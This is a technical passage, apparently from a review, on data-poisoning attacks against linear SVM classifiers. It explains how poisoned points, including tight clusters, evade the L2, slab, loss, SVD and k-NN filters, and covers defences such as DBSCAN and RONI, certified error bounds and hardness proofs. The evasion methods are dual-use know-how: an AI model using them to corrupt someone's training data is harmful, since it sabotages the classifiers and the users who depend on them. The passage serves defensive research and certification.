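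Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on artificial data with two features. The error surface is unbounded for a linear SVM, so they had to limit the region where the poisoned point could be placed, and the attack moved the point to a corner of that region. They also tried an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces the dot product between two points with a similarity score that never exceeds 1. Moving a point farther away then gives it no extra influence, and the attack stopped at a peak in the error surface inside the region.

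They then attacked linear SVMs trained to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits: 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images, the attacker had 500 validation images, and the test set had about 2,000 images per digit. The penalty setting, C = 1, corresponds to a λ of about 0.01. A single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The starting error rates already include the effect of one image with a flipped label, so the increase came from changing the pixels. The poisoned image gradually began to resemble the digit named by its false label. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter.

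One poisoned image per 100 clean ones is an ε of 1 percent, so the error rose by at least ten times ε. But *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* explains that these were the best results from five starting points. Without restarts, the attacker needed at least 4 to 6 percent of the training set (an ε of about 4.2 to 6.4 percent) to reach the same error. The results varied a lot between random samples. The attacker in these tests added several images one after another instead of optimising them together, so a better attack might need fewer.

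The small training set helped the attacker. One poisoned image added to 100 clean images makes up about 1 percent of the data, but it would have about 130 times less weight among the 13,007 images of MNIST-1-7. The defender also used no filter. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a single point would affect a classifier trained on a large, filtered dataset.

### Why stronger regularisation is no cure

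A stronger penalty on large weights limits how far the attack can move them. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) cites a bound for smooth losses. When a small share of the data is poisoned, the shift in the weights is at most that share times (2/λ)·K·L. Here K is the greatest length a feature vector can have, L is the steepest slope of the loss, and λ is the strength of the penalty, so doubling λ halves the bound.

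For a linear SVM with unbounded features, however, K is infinite and the bound gives no limit. A filter can make K finite, but a larger λ also shrinks the weights that the clean data would produce. The boundary depends on the direction of θ, not its length, so if the contributions to θ from the poisoned and clean points both shrink by half, the boundary stays where it is.

The worked example shows this exactly. With regularisation, the slope between w = −1/r and w = 1 is

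1.03λw − 1 + 0.03r.

At w = 0 the first term is zero, so the regulariser doesn't affect which way w moves from there. For any λ, the weight is positive if r is below 33.3 and negative if r is above it. At r = 40, increasing λ from zero to 10 changes the weight from −0.025 to −0.019, and the test error stays at 100 percent.

Stronger regularisation can turn a harmless attack into a successful one, because it limits how well the SVM can fit clean and poisoned points together. Suppose r is 40 and the poisoned points also have a value of 2 in an extra feature that is always zero in the clean data. The extra feature could be a word that appears only in the poisoned messages. The SVM can then use this feature to fit the poisoned points and the first feature to fit the clean ones.

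With λ = 0.002, the SVM fits every point with zero loss, and the test error is 0. The first weight is 1 and the extra weight is 20.5, so a poisoned point scores −40 + 41 = 1. With λ = 0.2, the penalty on a weight of 20.5 is too large. The SVM instead fits the poisoned points by making the first weight slightly negative, which works with small weights because their first feature is so large in magnitude. The weights become −0.013 and 0.24. A poisoned point still scores 1, but the classifier gets every clean point wrong. The solution switches from the first kind to the second at a λ of about 0.1.

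Koh and colleagues found that test error on the Enron dataset generally rose with the regularisation strength λ when the defender filtered the training data by distance from the centroids. However, they cite experiments without filters in which weaker regularisation made attacks more effective.

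## What do the usual filters check, and what do they miss?

A poisoned point gains influence from its distance, so an obvious defence is to filter out points that look unusual. Koh and colleagues tested five filters that cover the common ways of doing this. Each filter scores every training point by how unusual it looks and discards the highest-scoring points in each class.

### Five scores

| Filter | Score of a point x with label y | Assumption about clean data |
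|---|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from x to the centroid of class y | Members of a class resemble their average |
| Slab | Distance from x to the centroid of class y, measured only along the line through the two centroids | Only the direction that separates the classes matters |
| Loss | Hinge loss of the point under a first SVM, trained on all the data | Most points fit the general pattern |
| SVD | Distance from x to a low-dimensional subspace fitted to all the data | Features vary together in a limited number of ways |
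| k-NN | Distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set | Clean points have other points nearby |

The L2 filter treats all features alike, so many small deviations can outweigh a few large ones. An email that differs from the class centroid by 1 in each of 5,000 word counts is at a distance of about 71 from it. An email that differs by 20 in each of ten word counts is only about 63 away, although it looks much stranger to a human reader.

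The slab filter checks only one direction. If spam and legitimate mail differ on average in their use of "prize" but not of "the", adding 200 copies of "the" to an email doesn't raise its score. For a linear classifier, the loss filter also checks only one direction, but it learns that direction by training the first SVM.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the k directions that account for as much as possible of the total squared length of the feature vectors. If "dear" and "sincerely" almost always occur together, an email with twenty of one and none of the other lies far from the subspace these directions span. Koh and colleagues chose the smallest k that left less than 5 percent of the total squared length unexplained. For the k-NN filter, they used k = 5 neighbors.

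### From a score to a feasible set

The defender turns a score into a rule by choosing a threshold τ for each class, usually by deciding what share of the class to discard. The feasible set consists of the points that score below the threshold and obey the input format, such as whole-number word counts.

Each filter's feasible set, the set of points it accepts, has a different shape. The L2 filter accepts a ball around each centroid, and the slab filter accepts the region between two parallel planes. The loss filter accepts every point with y β·x above 1 − τ, where β is the weight vector of the first SVM, so it accepts everything on one side of a plane. The SVD filter accepts any point close enough to the subspace, no matter how far along the subspace it lies. The k-NN filter accepts a patchwork of regions around the existing data. A defender who runs several filters keeps only the points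 that all of them accept.

Discarding 5 percent of each class can leave many poisoned messages in the training set. About 30 percent of the clean Enron emails, or some 1,240 messages, are spam. If the attacker labels all 124 poisoned messages as spam, the class grows to about 1,365 messages and the filter removes 68. Even if the filter's score ranked every poisoned message above every clean one, 56 poisoned messages would remain.

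The defender fits all five filters to data that include the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish these from fixed filters, such as a rule that rejects any document containing an unapproved word. An attacker cannot change a fixed filter by adding data.

### Poisoned points that lie close together

The k-NN, SVD and loss filters are sensitive to small groups of points. An attacker can exploit this by placing the poisoned points close together, so that they make one another look normal.

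In the example with one useful feature, suppose there are 1,200 features in total, 10,000 clean points, and 300 poisoned points whose first feature is −40 and whose other features are all zero.

Clean points are typically about 49 apart because their noise differs. A single poisoned point would be about 52 from a typical clean point and might stand out. But with 300 copies in the same place, each copy is at distance zero from its fifth nearest neighbour, so the k-NN filter ranks the poisoned points as the most normal in the dataset.

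The poisoned points also get past the SVD filter. They add 300 × 40², or 480,000, to the squared length along the first feature, while the clean points add about 10,000 along each feature. The first feature therefore becomes the most important direction in the fitted subspace, and the poisoned points score almost zero because they lie exactly along it. If the 300 points had the same length but random directions, they would add only about 400 per feature and barely affect the subspace.

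The loss filter fails because the poison has already corrupted the first SVM, which fits the poisoned points and gets the clean ones wrong, so the filter discards clean points. If the poisoned points have a first feature of −30 instead of −40, the first SVM gets the clean points right. The poisoned points then have a loss of 31 and the filter removes them, but they had done no harm. Real data are less extreme, and a loss filter can remove poison that the first SVM fits only partly.

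Koh and colleagues measured how much clustering the poisoned points helps an attack on Enron with ε = 3 percent. They first ran an attack that optimised each poisoned point separately, which left the points far apart. The loss and SVD filters removed many of these points, and test error under those filters did not exceed 11 percent. The attack was substantially stronger when it used copies of two points.

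### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned points does not limit what an attacker can do to an SVM if the defender uses a fixed feasible set that is convex for each class. Convex here means that the set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points in the same class. If the attacker can produce certain weights with some number of poisoned points, they can produce the same weights with that number or fewer, using only copies of two points, one per class.

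Their proof works with the set of gradients that feasible points can supply. For an SVM, it comes down to taking averages:

1. The poisoned points affect the trained weights θ only through their combined pull, the sum of a y x in the stationarity condition. Because the regularised loss has a single minimum, any other poisoned points with the same sum produce the same θ.
2. Among the poisoned points labelled +1, those with θ·x above 1 have a = 0 and do not matter. Let A be the sum of the factors a for the others, and let x̄ be the average of those points, weighted by a. Their combined pull is then A x̄.
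3. The feasible set contains x̄, because a convex set contains every average of its points. The score θ·x̄ is at most 1, because none of the points in the average scores higher, so a copy of x̄ can pull at full strength.
4. A copies of x̄ therefore have the same combined pull as the original points. Each factor a is at most 1, so A is no larger than the number of points replaced.

The same steps apply to the class labelled −1. Three positive points at (−4, 2), (−2, 6) and (−6, 1), all pulling at full strength, have a combined pull of (−12, 9). Three copies of (−4, 3) have the same effect.

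The theorem allows fractional copies because A need not be a whole number, but rounding makes little difference when there are hundreds of points. The result also holds for logistic regression. For an SVM with k classes, the attacker needs at most k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

The L2, slab, loss and SVD filters all have convex feasible sets, and so does any combination of them. The theorem does not cover the k-NN filter, but two tight clusters pass it anyway. Requiring whole-number word counts breaks the convexity condition, since the average of an email with one "prize" and an email with none contains half a "prize". An attacker can still find the best fractional point and round each feature at random, turning 2.3 into 3 with probability 0.3 and into 2 otherwise. Rounding preserves the average but scatters the copies, so Koh and colleagues repeated each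 rounded email two or three times.

Assuming a fixed feasible set is also unrealistic, because a real filter changes with the poison. Koh and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that this change usually favours the attacker, since bringing the poisoned points together tends to make them look more normal.

### Deleting the duplicates

A defender could delete repeated points, but the attacker can then add a little random noise to each copy. The noise mostly cancels out in the copies' combined effect on the classifier.

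The defender could also delete near-duplicates, but the attacker may be able to evade this by spreading the poisoned points out. In the same example with 5,000 features, clean points lie about 100 apart and about 71 from their class centroid. If the attacker adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.8 to the 4,999 noise features of each poisoned point, the poisoned points lie about 80 apart and about 70 from the true centroid, so an L2 filter with a radius of 71 would still accept most of them. To remove them as near-duplicates, the defender would need a cut-off close to the normal spacing of the clean data. In real mail, such a cut-off would also delete newsletters, receipts and other legitimate messages that resemble one another.

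### Stable filters leave a large feasible set

Clustering works less well against the L2 and slab filters, because they depend on averages over whole classes. Suppose ε = 3 percent, the classes are equal in size, and the attacker puts all the poison into one of them. That class then has 6 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. If the poisoned points lie within a distance R of the true centroid, they shift the estimated centroid by at most 0.06/1.06 of R, or just under 6 percent, so the ball that the L2 filter accepts barely moves.

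The slab filter is less secure. In the example with 1,200 features, that shift is about as large as the distance between the two centroids, so the poison can greatly change the line the slab filter relies on. The danger is smaller when the clean classes are compact and far apart.

Even if the centroids do not move, the L2 filter leaves a large feasible set in high dimensions, because its radius has to allow for the noise in every feature. The slab filter limits distance in one direction but allows any distance at right angles to it. Steinhardt and colleagues combined both filters, used the true centroids and set the thresholds to exclude about 30 percent of the clean data. They found that the filters still left the attacker a large feasible set on IMDB, and they attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the set without moving the two classes further apart.

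Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated detector would solve the problem, even if it described the clean data better than a ball or a slab does. Such a detector might use a generative model, which learns what realistic examples look like by learning to produce them. But for some ordinary distributions, including the multivariate normal, even a perfect model of the clean data could not stop an attacker from substantially shifting the statistics of the training set.

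Suppose clean examples have 10,000 independent standard normal features. The attacker draws one example from this distribution and adds 3 copies of it for every 100 clean examples. A detector that checks examples one at a time cannot tell a copy from a clean example, since both come from the same distribution. But the copied example has a length of about 100, so the copies move the average of the data by about 2.9, nearly three times the standard deviation of a single feature. The attacker can avoid exact duplicates by mixing each copy with fresh noise, but this makes the shift smaller.

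Researchers already know how to find images that look normal but cause a neural network to make mistakes. Koh and colleagues expect that attackers could use similar methods against a learned detector.

### Keeping only the largest dense region

The k-NN filter accepts a tight cluster of poison wherever it lies. A density-based filter can reject such a cluster because it is separate from the rest of the data. In *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) studied a filter of this kind based on DBSCAN, a clustering method that Laishram and Phoha applied to SVM poisoning in 2016.

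The defender runs DBSCAN on each class separately, with a radius r and a minimum count m. A point is a core point if more than m training points lie within distance r of it. Core points within r of each other belong to the same cluster, and other points within r of a core point join its cluster. The defender keeps only the largest cluster in each class.

Ding and colleagues first considered a more direct approach. If z of the n training points are poisoned, the defender could look for the n − z points that an SVM can separate with the widest margin, and train only on those. They proved that this problem is NP-complete even in a simple one-class version, where the SVM only has to separate the points from the origin. This means no efficient algorithm can solve it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

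The proof converts a logic puzzle into a set of points. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of opposite points, and one further pair serves as a reference. The origin lies midway between the points of each pair, so no plane can separate both points from it. The defender may discard only as many outliers as there are pairs, and therefore has to discard exactly one point from each, which sets every variable to true or false. Each condition in the puzzle becomes another point that narrows the margin if those choices violate the condition. The widest margin reaches a certain value only if some set of choices satisfies every condition.

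Ding and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm is likely to find even a nearly optimal solution, but their proof supports a narrower claim. The difference in margin between solvable and unsolvable puzzles shrinks as the number of variables grows, so the proof rules out algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the best margin in a modest amount of computing time. It does not rule out an efficient algorithm that always gets within, say, 10 percent of the best margin.

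Given enough clean data, the DBSCAN filter provably works when the clean points of a class come from one connected region with a smooth boundary and every poisoned point lies at least a distance δ outside it. All the clean points then link up into one cluster, and the gap keeps the poisoned points out, so the largest cluster is exactly the clean data.

The amount of data needed depends on the doubling dimension ρ of the region, a measure of how many directions the data vary in. It is the smallest ρ such that 2^ρ balls of half the radius can always cover the part of the region inside any ball. ρ is small for a flat sheet, even in a space with thousands of features. But the required sample grows at least as fast as (Δ/δ)^(2ρ), where Δ is the diameter of the region. If Δ is ten times δ and ρ is 5, that is 10 billion points, ignoring constant factors. Ding and colleagues call the bound overly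 conservative because it requires removing every poisoned point, and they found that the filter worked well with less data.

One study compared DBSCAN with the L2, slab, loss and k-NN filters on artificial data and on three real datasets. The real datasets had 16 to 112 features, and the tests on them used ε from 4 to 10 percent. DBSCAN generally preserved accuracy better than the other defences. On the artificial data, the loss and k-NN filters identified poisoned points very poorly, with F1 scores below 0.1. The F1 score combines the share of removed points that were poisoned with the share of poisoned points that were removed, and a perfect filter scores 1.

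These results are little evidence of how well DBSCAN would work against an attacker who knows the defender uses it. Ding and colleagues tested one attack that Koh and colleagues had designed against the five older filters, and one that only flips labels. Such an attacker could lay a trail of points from the clean region to the poisoned cluster so that the two merge. With a minimum count of 5, as in the experiments, two or three points for every distance r along the trail would be enough. The attacker could also place poison inside the clean region or just outside it, where the theorem does not apply.

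The defender in these experiments also knew how many points were poisoned. Ding and colleagues adjusted r until the largest cluster was the same size as the clean data. A real defender would have to guess the number of poisoned points, and a guess that is too low could leave some of them in the training data.

### Testing each point on trusted data

All the filters so far evaluate a point by its position or by how well a model fits it. A defender with some trusted data can instead measure the point's effect on a classifier. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed such a test, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). The defender checks how adding each email to a training set affects performance, and leaves out emails that make it much worse. In their experiments, this check used a training set of 20 messages and a test set of 50.

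RONI was developed to protect SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. In a "dictionary attack," the attacker sends emails that contain almost every English word. SpamBayes learns from them as spam, so it starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. With 101 attack emails added to 10,000 clean ones, an ε of about 1 percent, most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter. The attack emails are so long that, in one version, 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many words as all the clean emails together.

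An email of that size can do visible damage on its own. Nelson and colleagues reported that RONI was effective against some attacks, but it tests one point at a time, so it can miss points that are harmful only in combination. In the example with one useful feature, ignoring the noise features, a single poisoned point with a first feature below −20 reverses an SVM trained on 20 trusted points, so RONI would reject the points at −40. With 100 trusted points, one poisoned point at −40 doesn't change the predictions, so RONI would accept it, even though 3 such points per 100 clean ones reverse the classifier. A larger trusted set makes the test less sensitive, while a very small one makes it more likely to reject unusual but clean examples. An attacker who knows that the trusted set has 20 points can place the poisoned points at −19, where each one passes, but the attack then needs an ε of about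 5.3 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

Trusted data can also repair the k-NN filter. Koh and colleagues describe a version by Paudice and colleagues that measures distances only to trusted points, so poisoned points no longer make one another look normal. But this filter may reject clean examples of a kind that the trusted set lacks. It also depends on the trusted set being clean, and an attacker might get poison into that set with examples whose labels look correct to the people who check them.

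## How large can the error be for a given filter and dataset?

Steinhardt and colleagues compute an approximate upper bound on the error that any εn poisoned points could cause for a given filter and clean dataset, instead of testing attacks one at a time. The same computation produces an attack, and comparing the error it causes with the bound shows how far the bound may be from the real worst case.

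### Deriving the bound

In this derivation, a cap on the length of θ takes the place of the penalty on large weights, so the defender minimises the total hinge loss alone. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test error with quantities that are easier to handle:

1. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the test error is at most the average hinge loss on new examples.
2. If there are enough data and the weights are not too large, the average loss on new examples is close to the average loss on the clean training points.
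3. The hinge loss is never negative, so the loss on the clean points is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned points together.

The last quantity is useful because it is what the defender minimises. If the filter does not change the clean data much, the worst case is approximately

M = max over feasible poisoned points of [min over θ of (1/n) × total hinge loss on all points].

The attacker still has to choose εn points jointly here, because the defender's θ depends on all of them. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the defender commits to θ first and the attacker responds. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the result is at least M. It is also much easier to compute. Once θ is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss and nothing else, so the best attack is εn copies of the feasible point with the largest loss. The total loss per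 clean point is then

U(θ) = average hinge loss on the clean points + ε × largest hinge loss of any feasible point.

For every permitted θ, U(θ) is an upper bound on M, because the trained SVM's total loss is no higher than that of θ on the same data, and the total loss of θ cannot exceed U(θ). Some of these bounds are useless. For example, at θ = 0 every point has a loss of 1, so U is 1 + ε, which is more than 100 percent. The defender therefore looks for the θ with the smallest U.

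The argument resembles the three-line proof for the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, except that a poisoned point can add as much loss as the worst point the filter accepts, instead of at most one mistake.

In the earlier example with one useful feature, suppose ε is 3 percent and the filter limits the attacker to r = 2. At a weight of 1, the clean points have zero loss. The worst feasible point has first feature −2 and label +1, so its loss is 3. This gives U = 0.03 × 3 = 0.09, so the test error is at most 9 percent. The true error is 0, because the SVM still learns a weight of 1. The difference comes from the third step. The attack raises the total loss to 0.09 per clean point, but all of that loss falls on the poisoned points.

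### Finding a matching attack

U is convex for any feasible set, so the defender can minimise it in small steps. Steinhardt and colleagues start from θ = 0 and repeat the following εn times:

1. Find the feasible point with the largest hinge loss under the current θ.
2. Compute U(θ) and keep the smallest value so far.
3. Add the point to the attack, and move θ in the direction that reduces the loss on the clean data and on this point.

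For an SVM, the first step is to find the point in the feasible set with the smallest y θ·x. With the L2 and slab filters, this is a standard optimisation problem, solved once for each label. On MNIST-1-7 with ε = 30 percent, the procedure takes about 3,900 rounds and produces as many poisoned points.

The collected points form a strong attack because of a result about online learning, where a learner has to choose θ before seeing each new point. Each new point is the worst one for the current θ, so the learner's loss in that round is U(θ), and its average loss over all rounds is at least the smallest U found. The best single θ that the learner could have used in every round is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the collected points, and its average loss is exactly the training loss that the attack causes. The difference between these two averages is the learner's average regret, which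 shrinks roughly as 1/√(εn) or faster for this method. The gap between the bound and the attack's training loss is no larger than the average regret, so the two are nearly equal on a large dataset.

However, they meet in training loss, and not necessarily in test error. In the example with r = 2, an attack that reaches the bound exactly causes no test errors.

### Results with the true centroids

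The first experiments used an oracle filter, which combines the L2 and slab filters and measures distances from the true class centroids. If an attack gets past the oracle filter, a filter that estimates the centroids is unlikely to be safe.

On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, the bound stayed below 0.1 even at ε = 30 percent. The certified maximum error was 7 percent for MNIST-1-7 and 10 percent for Dogfish, and no attack tested raised the test error above 4 percent. These figures are far below the 30-point increase that an attacker can force on the worst-case distribution, because the true centroids rule out many alternative explanations of the data.

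Except at small ε, the SVM fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so nearly all of its loss fell on the clean data and the third step of the derivation added little slack. The attack also did more damage than two simpler ones. Flipping the labels of copied points was too weak. Biggio and colleagues' method, which moves poisoned points step by step to increase the test loss, seemed to get stuck in local optima.

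The text datasets were much easier to attack. On IMDB, 3 percent poisoned data raised the test error from 12 to 23 percent, even though every poisoned review had to pass the oracle filter. The bound was also much less informative. Requiring whole-number word counts makes the worst feasible point much harder to find, so Steinhardt and colleagues dropped this requirement when they computed the bound. For the attack, they used an approximate solver on Enron and random rounding on IMDB, which was too large for the solver.

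Both shortcuts widen the gap, because the first raises the upper bound and the second weakens the attack. The worst-case error on IMDB is therefore at least 23 percent, and the upper bound is far higher. Koh and colleagues later used an improved version of this attack to reach 29 percent error against other filters.

### When the poison moves the filter

Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with a filter that estimates the centroids from the mixed data. This filter was much weaker than the oracle filter at ε = 30 percent.

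| Dataset | ε | Test error without poison | Highest test error, true centroids | Certified maximum, true centroids | Test error under attack, estimated centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | 1% | 4% or less | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 1% | 4% or less | 10% | 22% |
| IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% | far above the attack | not tested |

The attack on MNIST-1-7 puts almost all the poison in one place. This moves the estimated centroid of one class towards the poison and rotates the line between the two centroids, so the slab filter accepts points it would have rejected before.

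A two-dimensional example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the two clean classes are the same size, with the positive centroid at (1, 0) and the negative centroid at (−1, 0). With ε = 30 percent, the attacker places all the poison at (−3, 2.31) and labels it positive. These points lie well beyond the negative centroid. Along the line through the two clean centroids, they are 4 units from the positive centroid, twice the distance between the centroids, so an oracle slab filter would normally remove them.

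The positive class now contains 60 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, which moves its estimated centroid to (−0.5, 0.87) and tilts the line between the estimated centroids by 60 degrees. Along the new line, the poisoned points are at distance zero from the estimated centroid, so the slab filter treats them as normal. Their straight-line distance from it is still 2.9, but an L2 filter has to allow distances that large if the clean points also vary in about ten noise features.

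With ε = 3 percent, the same trick requires the attacker to raise the second coordinate from 2.31 to 11.2 to get a slab score of zero with a first coordinate of −3. The poison is then 11.2 away from the estimated centroid, where the L2 filter is much more likely to catch it. This fits the results on MNIST-1-7, where the training loss stayed at or below 0.12 for ε up to 5 percent. A 12 percent ceiling is still weaker than the 7 percent the oracle filter guarantees against six times as much poison.

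The bound is harder to compute for this filter because every poisoned point affects which other points the filter accepts. Steinhardt and colleagues simplify the problem by averaging points, as in the proof that two distinct points are enough against a fixed filter. Averaging also leaves the estimated centroids unchanged. But the attacker may now also need points with zero hinge loss, which don't affect the SVM directly but help to move a centroid, so the attack needs at most four distinct points, two per class.

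For a given split of the poison among the four locations, a standard solver finds the most damaging positions. The search repeats this for many random splits and keeps the worst result. If it misses the worst split, the computed bound is too low, so this certificate is less reliable than the one for a fixed filter. The attack is also no longer guaranteed to come close to the bound.

### What the bound leaves open

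The defender needs clean data to compute U, so Steinhardt and colleagues intend the method for the design stage. A company that plans to filter user-submitted images, for example, could first test its filter on known image datasets. The result gives no guarantee for the images that users later submit.

The loss also has to be convex, because the argument relies on the defender finding the minimum. The bound therefore does not cover a defender who trains with the ramp loss. Each bound covers only one filter with one set of thresholds, so changing either requires computing a new bound.

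The step from training loss to test loss is an approximation too. Steinhardt and colleagues cite a theorem that limits the gap, with 95 percent probability, to

B × (√(4/n) + √(log(20)/(2n))),

where B is the largest score that any permitted θ can give to an example. For the 13,007 training images of MNIST-1-7, this is about 0.028 × B. If scores can reach 10, the theorem allows a gap of 0.28, which is several times the certified loss. Measured test losses can show that the gap is smaller for particular attacks, but that evidence does not cover every attack.

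Finally, the derivation assumes that the filter keeps all the clean data. This assumption calls for some caution when the thresholds exclude about 30 percent of that data.

### Following the training process

Later methods drop the assumption that training reaches a minimum and bound the training steps themselves. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, consider a learner that processes the data in batches and adjusts its weights a little after each one. Their method keeps an interval for every weight that contains all the values an attacker could produce:

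1. At the start, each interval contains only the initial weight.
2. For each batch, the method bounds the adjustment that every example could cause, for all weights in the current intervals.
3. It assumes that the attacker controls the n most damaging examples in the batch, and widens the intervals accordingly.
4. After training, it certifies a prediction if every combination of weights in the intervals gives the same answer.

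If the attacker can use any features, the learner also has to clip each example's contribution at a fixed size to limit how much distant points can affect the result. Suppose the attacker can replace 3 examples in a batch of 100, and clipping keeps each contribution between −1 and 1. The replacements can then change the average contribution by up to 0.06. If the learner multiplies that average by 0.1 before adjusting the weight, each batch can widen the interval by up to 0.006 in each direction. Over 100 batches, the interval can widen by up to 0.6 in each direction, before counting the extra uncertainty about the clean examples' contributions.

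This approach also works for neural networks, but the intervals can become too wide to be useful because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once. The points that most damage one weight are rarely those that most damage another. Useful results often require larger batches or less training than usual. The limit n also applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset.

On MNIST with changed labels, the certificates, which need only one model, were never stronger than those from voting among thousands of separately trained models. They did better on retinal scans, where the researchers retrained part of a network to recognise a new disease class. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until an adversary could relabel about 600 of the 3,000 new-class images in each batch.

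*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the removal of training data and to privacy guarantees. It also calculates tighter bounds with mixed-integer programming, which solves problems that combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) put the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into a single mixed-integer program. Each possible solution is a real attack, and the solver also computes a limit that no attack can exceed. When the best attack found reaches that limit, the answer is exact for the given starting parameters and order of the data.

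Finding the exact worst case takes a great deal of computation. For a linear SVM with 100 training points and nine features, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only for five or fewer changed labels. With more changes, it still gave a valid bound. The older interval methods certified an accuracy of 0 percent in all of these small tests, so the extra computation did improve the guarantee.

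### How hard is an exact answer?

Computing an exact certificate requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, since the attacker optimises the poison and the defender then optimises θ. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that such nested problems are NP-hard even when both parts are linear. For SVMs, however, the inner problem is simple to describe, because the stationarity condition determines the trained weights.

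*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) uses this condition to turn the nested problem into a single mixed-integer program. The program covers SVMs with any kernel (a similarity score that replaces the dot product). It also covers extremely wide neural networks, because training one is equivalent to training such an SVM. The program needs three yes-or-no variables per training label, so it works only for small training sets.

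Sabanayagam and colleagues also compared two kinds of robustness certificate. A certificate for one prediction assumes the attacker can choose the worst training labels for that prediction alone. A collective certificate assumes the attacker chooses one set of labels for the whole test set, as an indiscriminate attacker must. In one experiment, the attacker could change 4 of the 20 training labels. No model had any prediction that was safe when considered separately, but for every model shown, any one attack was certain to leave more than 40 percent of predictions unchanged. Adding up the results for separate predictions can therefore greatly overstate the damage from an indiscriminate attack.

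In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the new labels and gives a chosen test point the label the attacker wants. In one dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, changing two labels was enough for a 0 to be classified as a 4. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether fewer than a given number of changes is enough.

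The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a training example with label −1 and a single feature of its own. Each link becomes an example with label +1 that has the features of its two endpoints and one extra feature that all link examples share. The test example has only the shared feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative.

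For a classifier without a constant term, the shared feature then needs a negative weight. A link can stay positive only if at least one of its endpoints has a positive weight, and that requires changing the endpoint's label. The changed labels must therefore include at least one endpoint of every link. Changing a link's own label doesn't reduce the number of changes, because the attacker could change the label of one of its endpoints instead. For a triangle, the attacker needs two changes.

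Gupta and colleagues also allow a constant term, and their proof sketch has a gap in that case. A classifier with weight 1 on every feature and a constant of −2 fits all the original labels and already classifies the test example as negative, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. Adding enough copies of an all-zero example labelled +1 closes the gap by preventing a negative constant, and the rest of the argument then works.

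The theorem is about whether any linear classifier could produce the unwanted prediction, and it does not show that the question is hard for every particular learner. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is easy for an SVM with very strong regularisation. In the notation used here, λ must be at least as large as every training point's average absolute similarity to the training set. The stationarity condition then keeps every score between −1 and 1, whatever the labels are, so every training point has the maximum weight.

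The prediction becomes a weighted vote, in which each training point votes for its own label with a weight equal to its similarity to the test point. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the total. If the contributions are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, the total is 7. Flipping the largest reduces it to 1, and flipping the next reduces it to −3, so changing the prediction takes at least two flips.

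With this method, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some correct predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, when the attacker could change 1,000 labels, or 2 percent. The defender doesn't need clean labels to compute such a certificate. If at most 1,000 of the defender's labels are wrong, changing at most 1,000 of them would recover the clean labels, so a prediction that stays the same under all such changes is the one the clean data would have produced.

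Choosing λ to satisfy the certificate's condition may produce a less accurate classifier than a better-chosen λ would, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report competitive accuracy. The certificate also depends on the features staying fixed. An attacker who can add points far from the origin can break the condition on λ, and the certificate then no longer applies.

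## Why are some datasets easy to poison and others hard?

With 3 percent poisoned data and no filter, the best known attacks raise an SVM's test error by about 32 percentage points on Enron but by only 2.4 points on MNIST-1-7. Much of the difference seems to come from how far apart the two classes are, how much each class varies, and how extreme a poisoned point can be.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran four published attacks against undefended linear classifiers. On any one dataset, the attacks mostly did similar damage. The attacker had to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 for the digits, and had to keep each feature of Enron and Dogfish within the range it covers in the real data. The results for SVMs at ε = 3 percent were:

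| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

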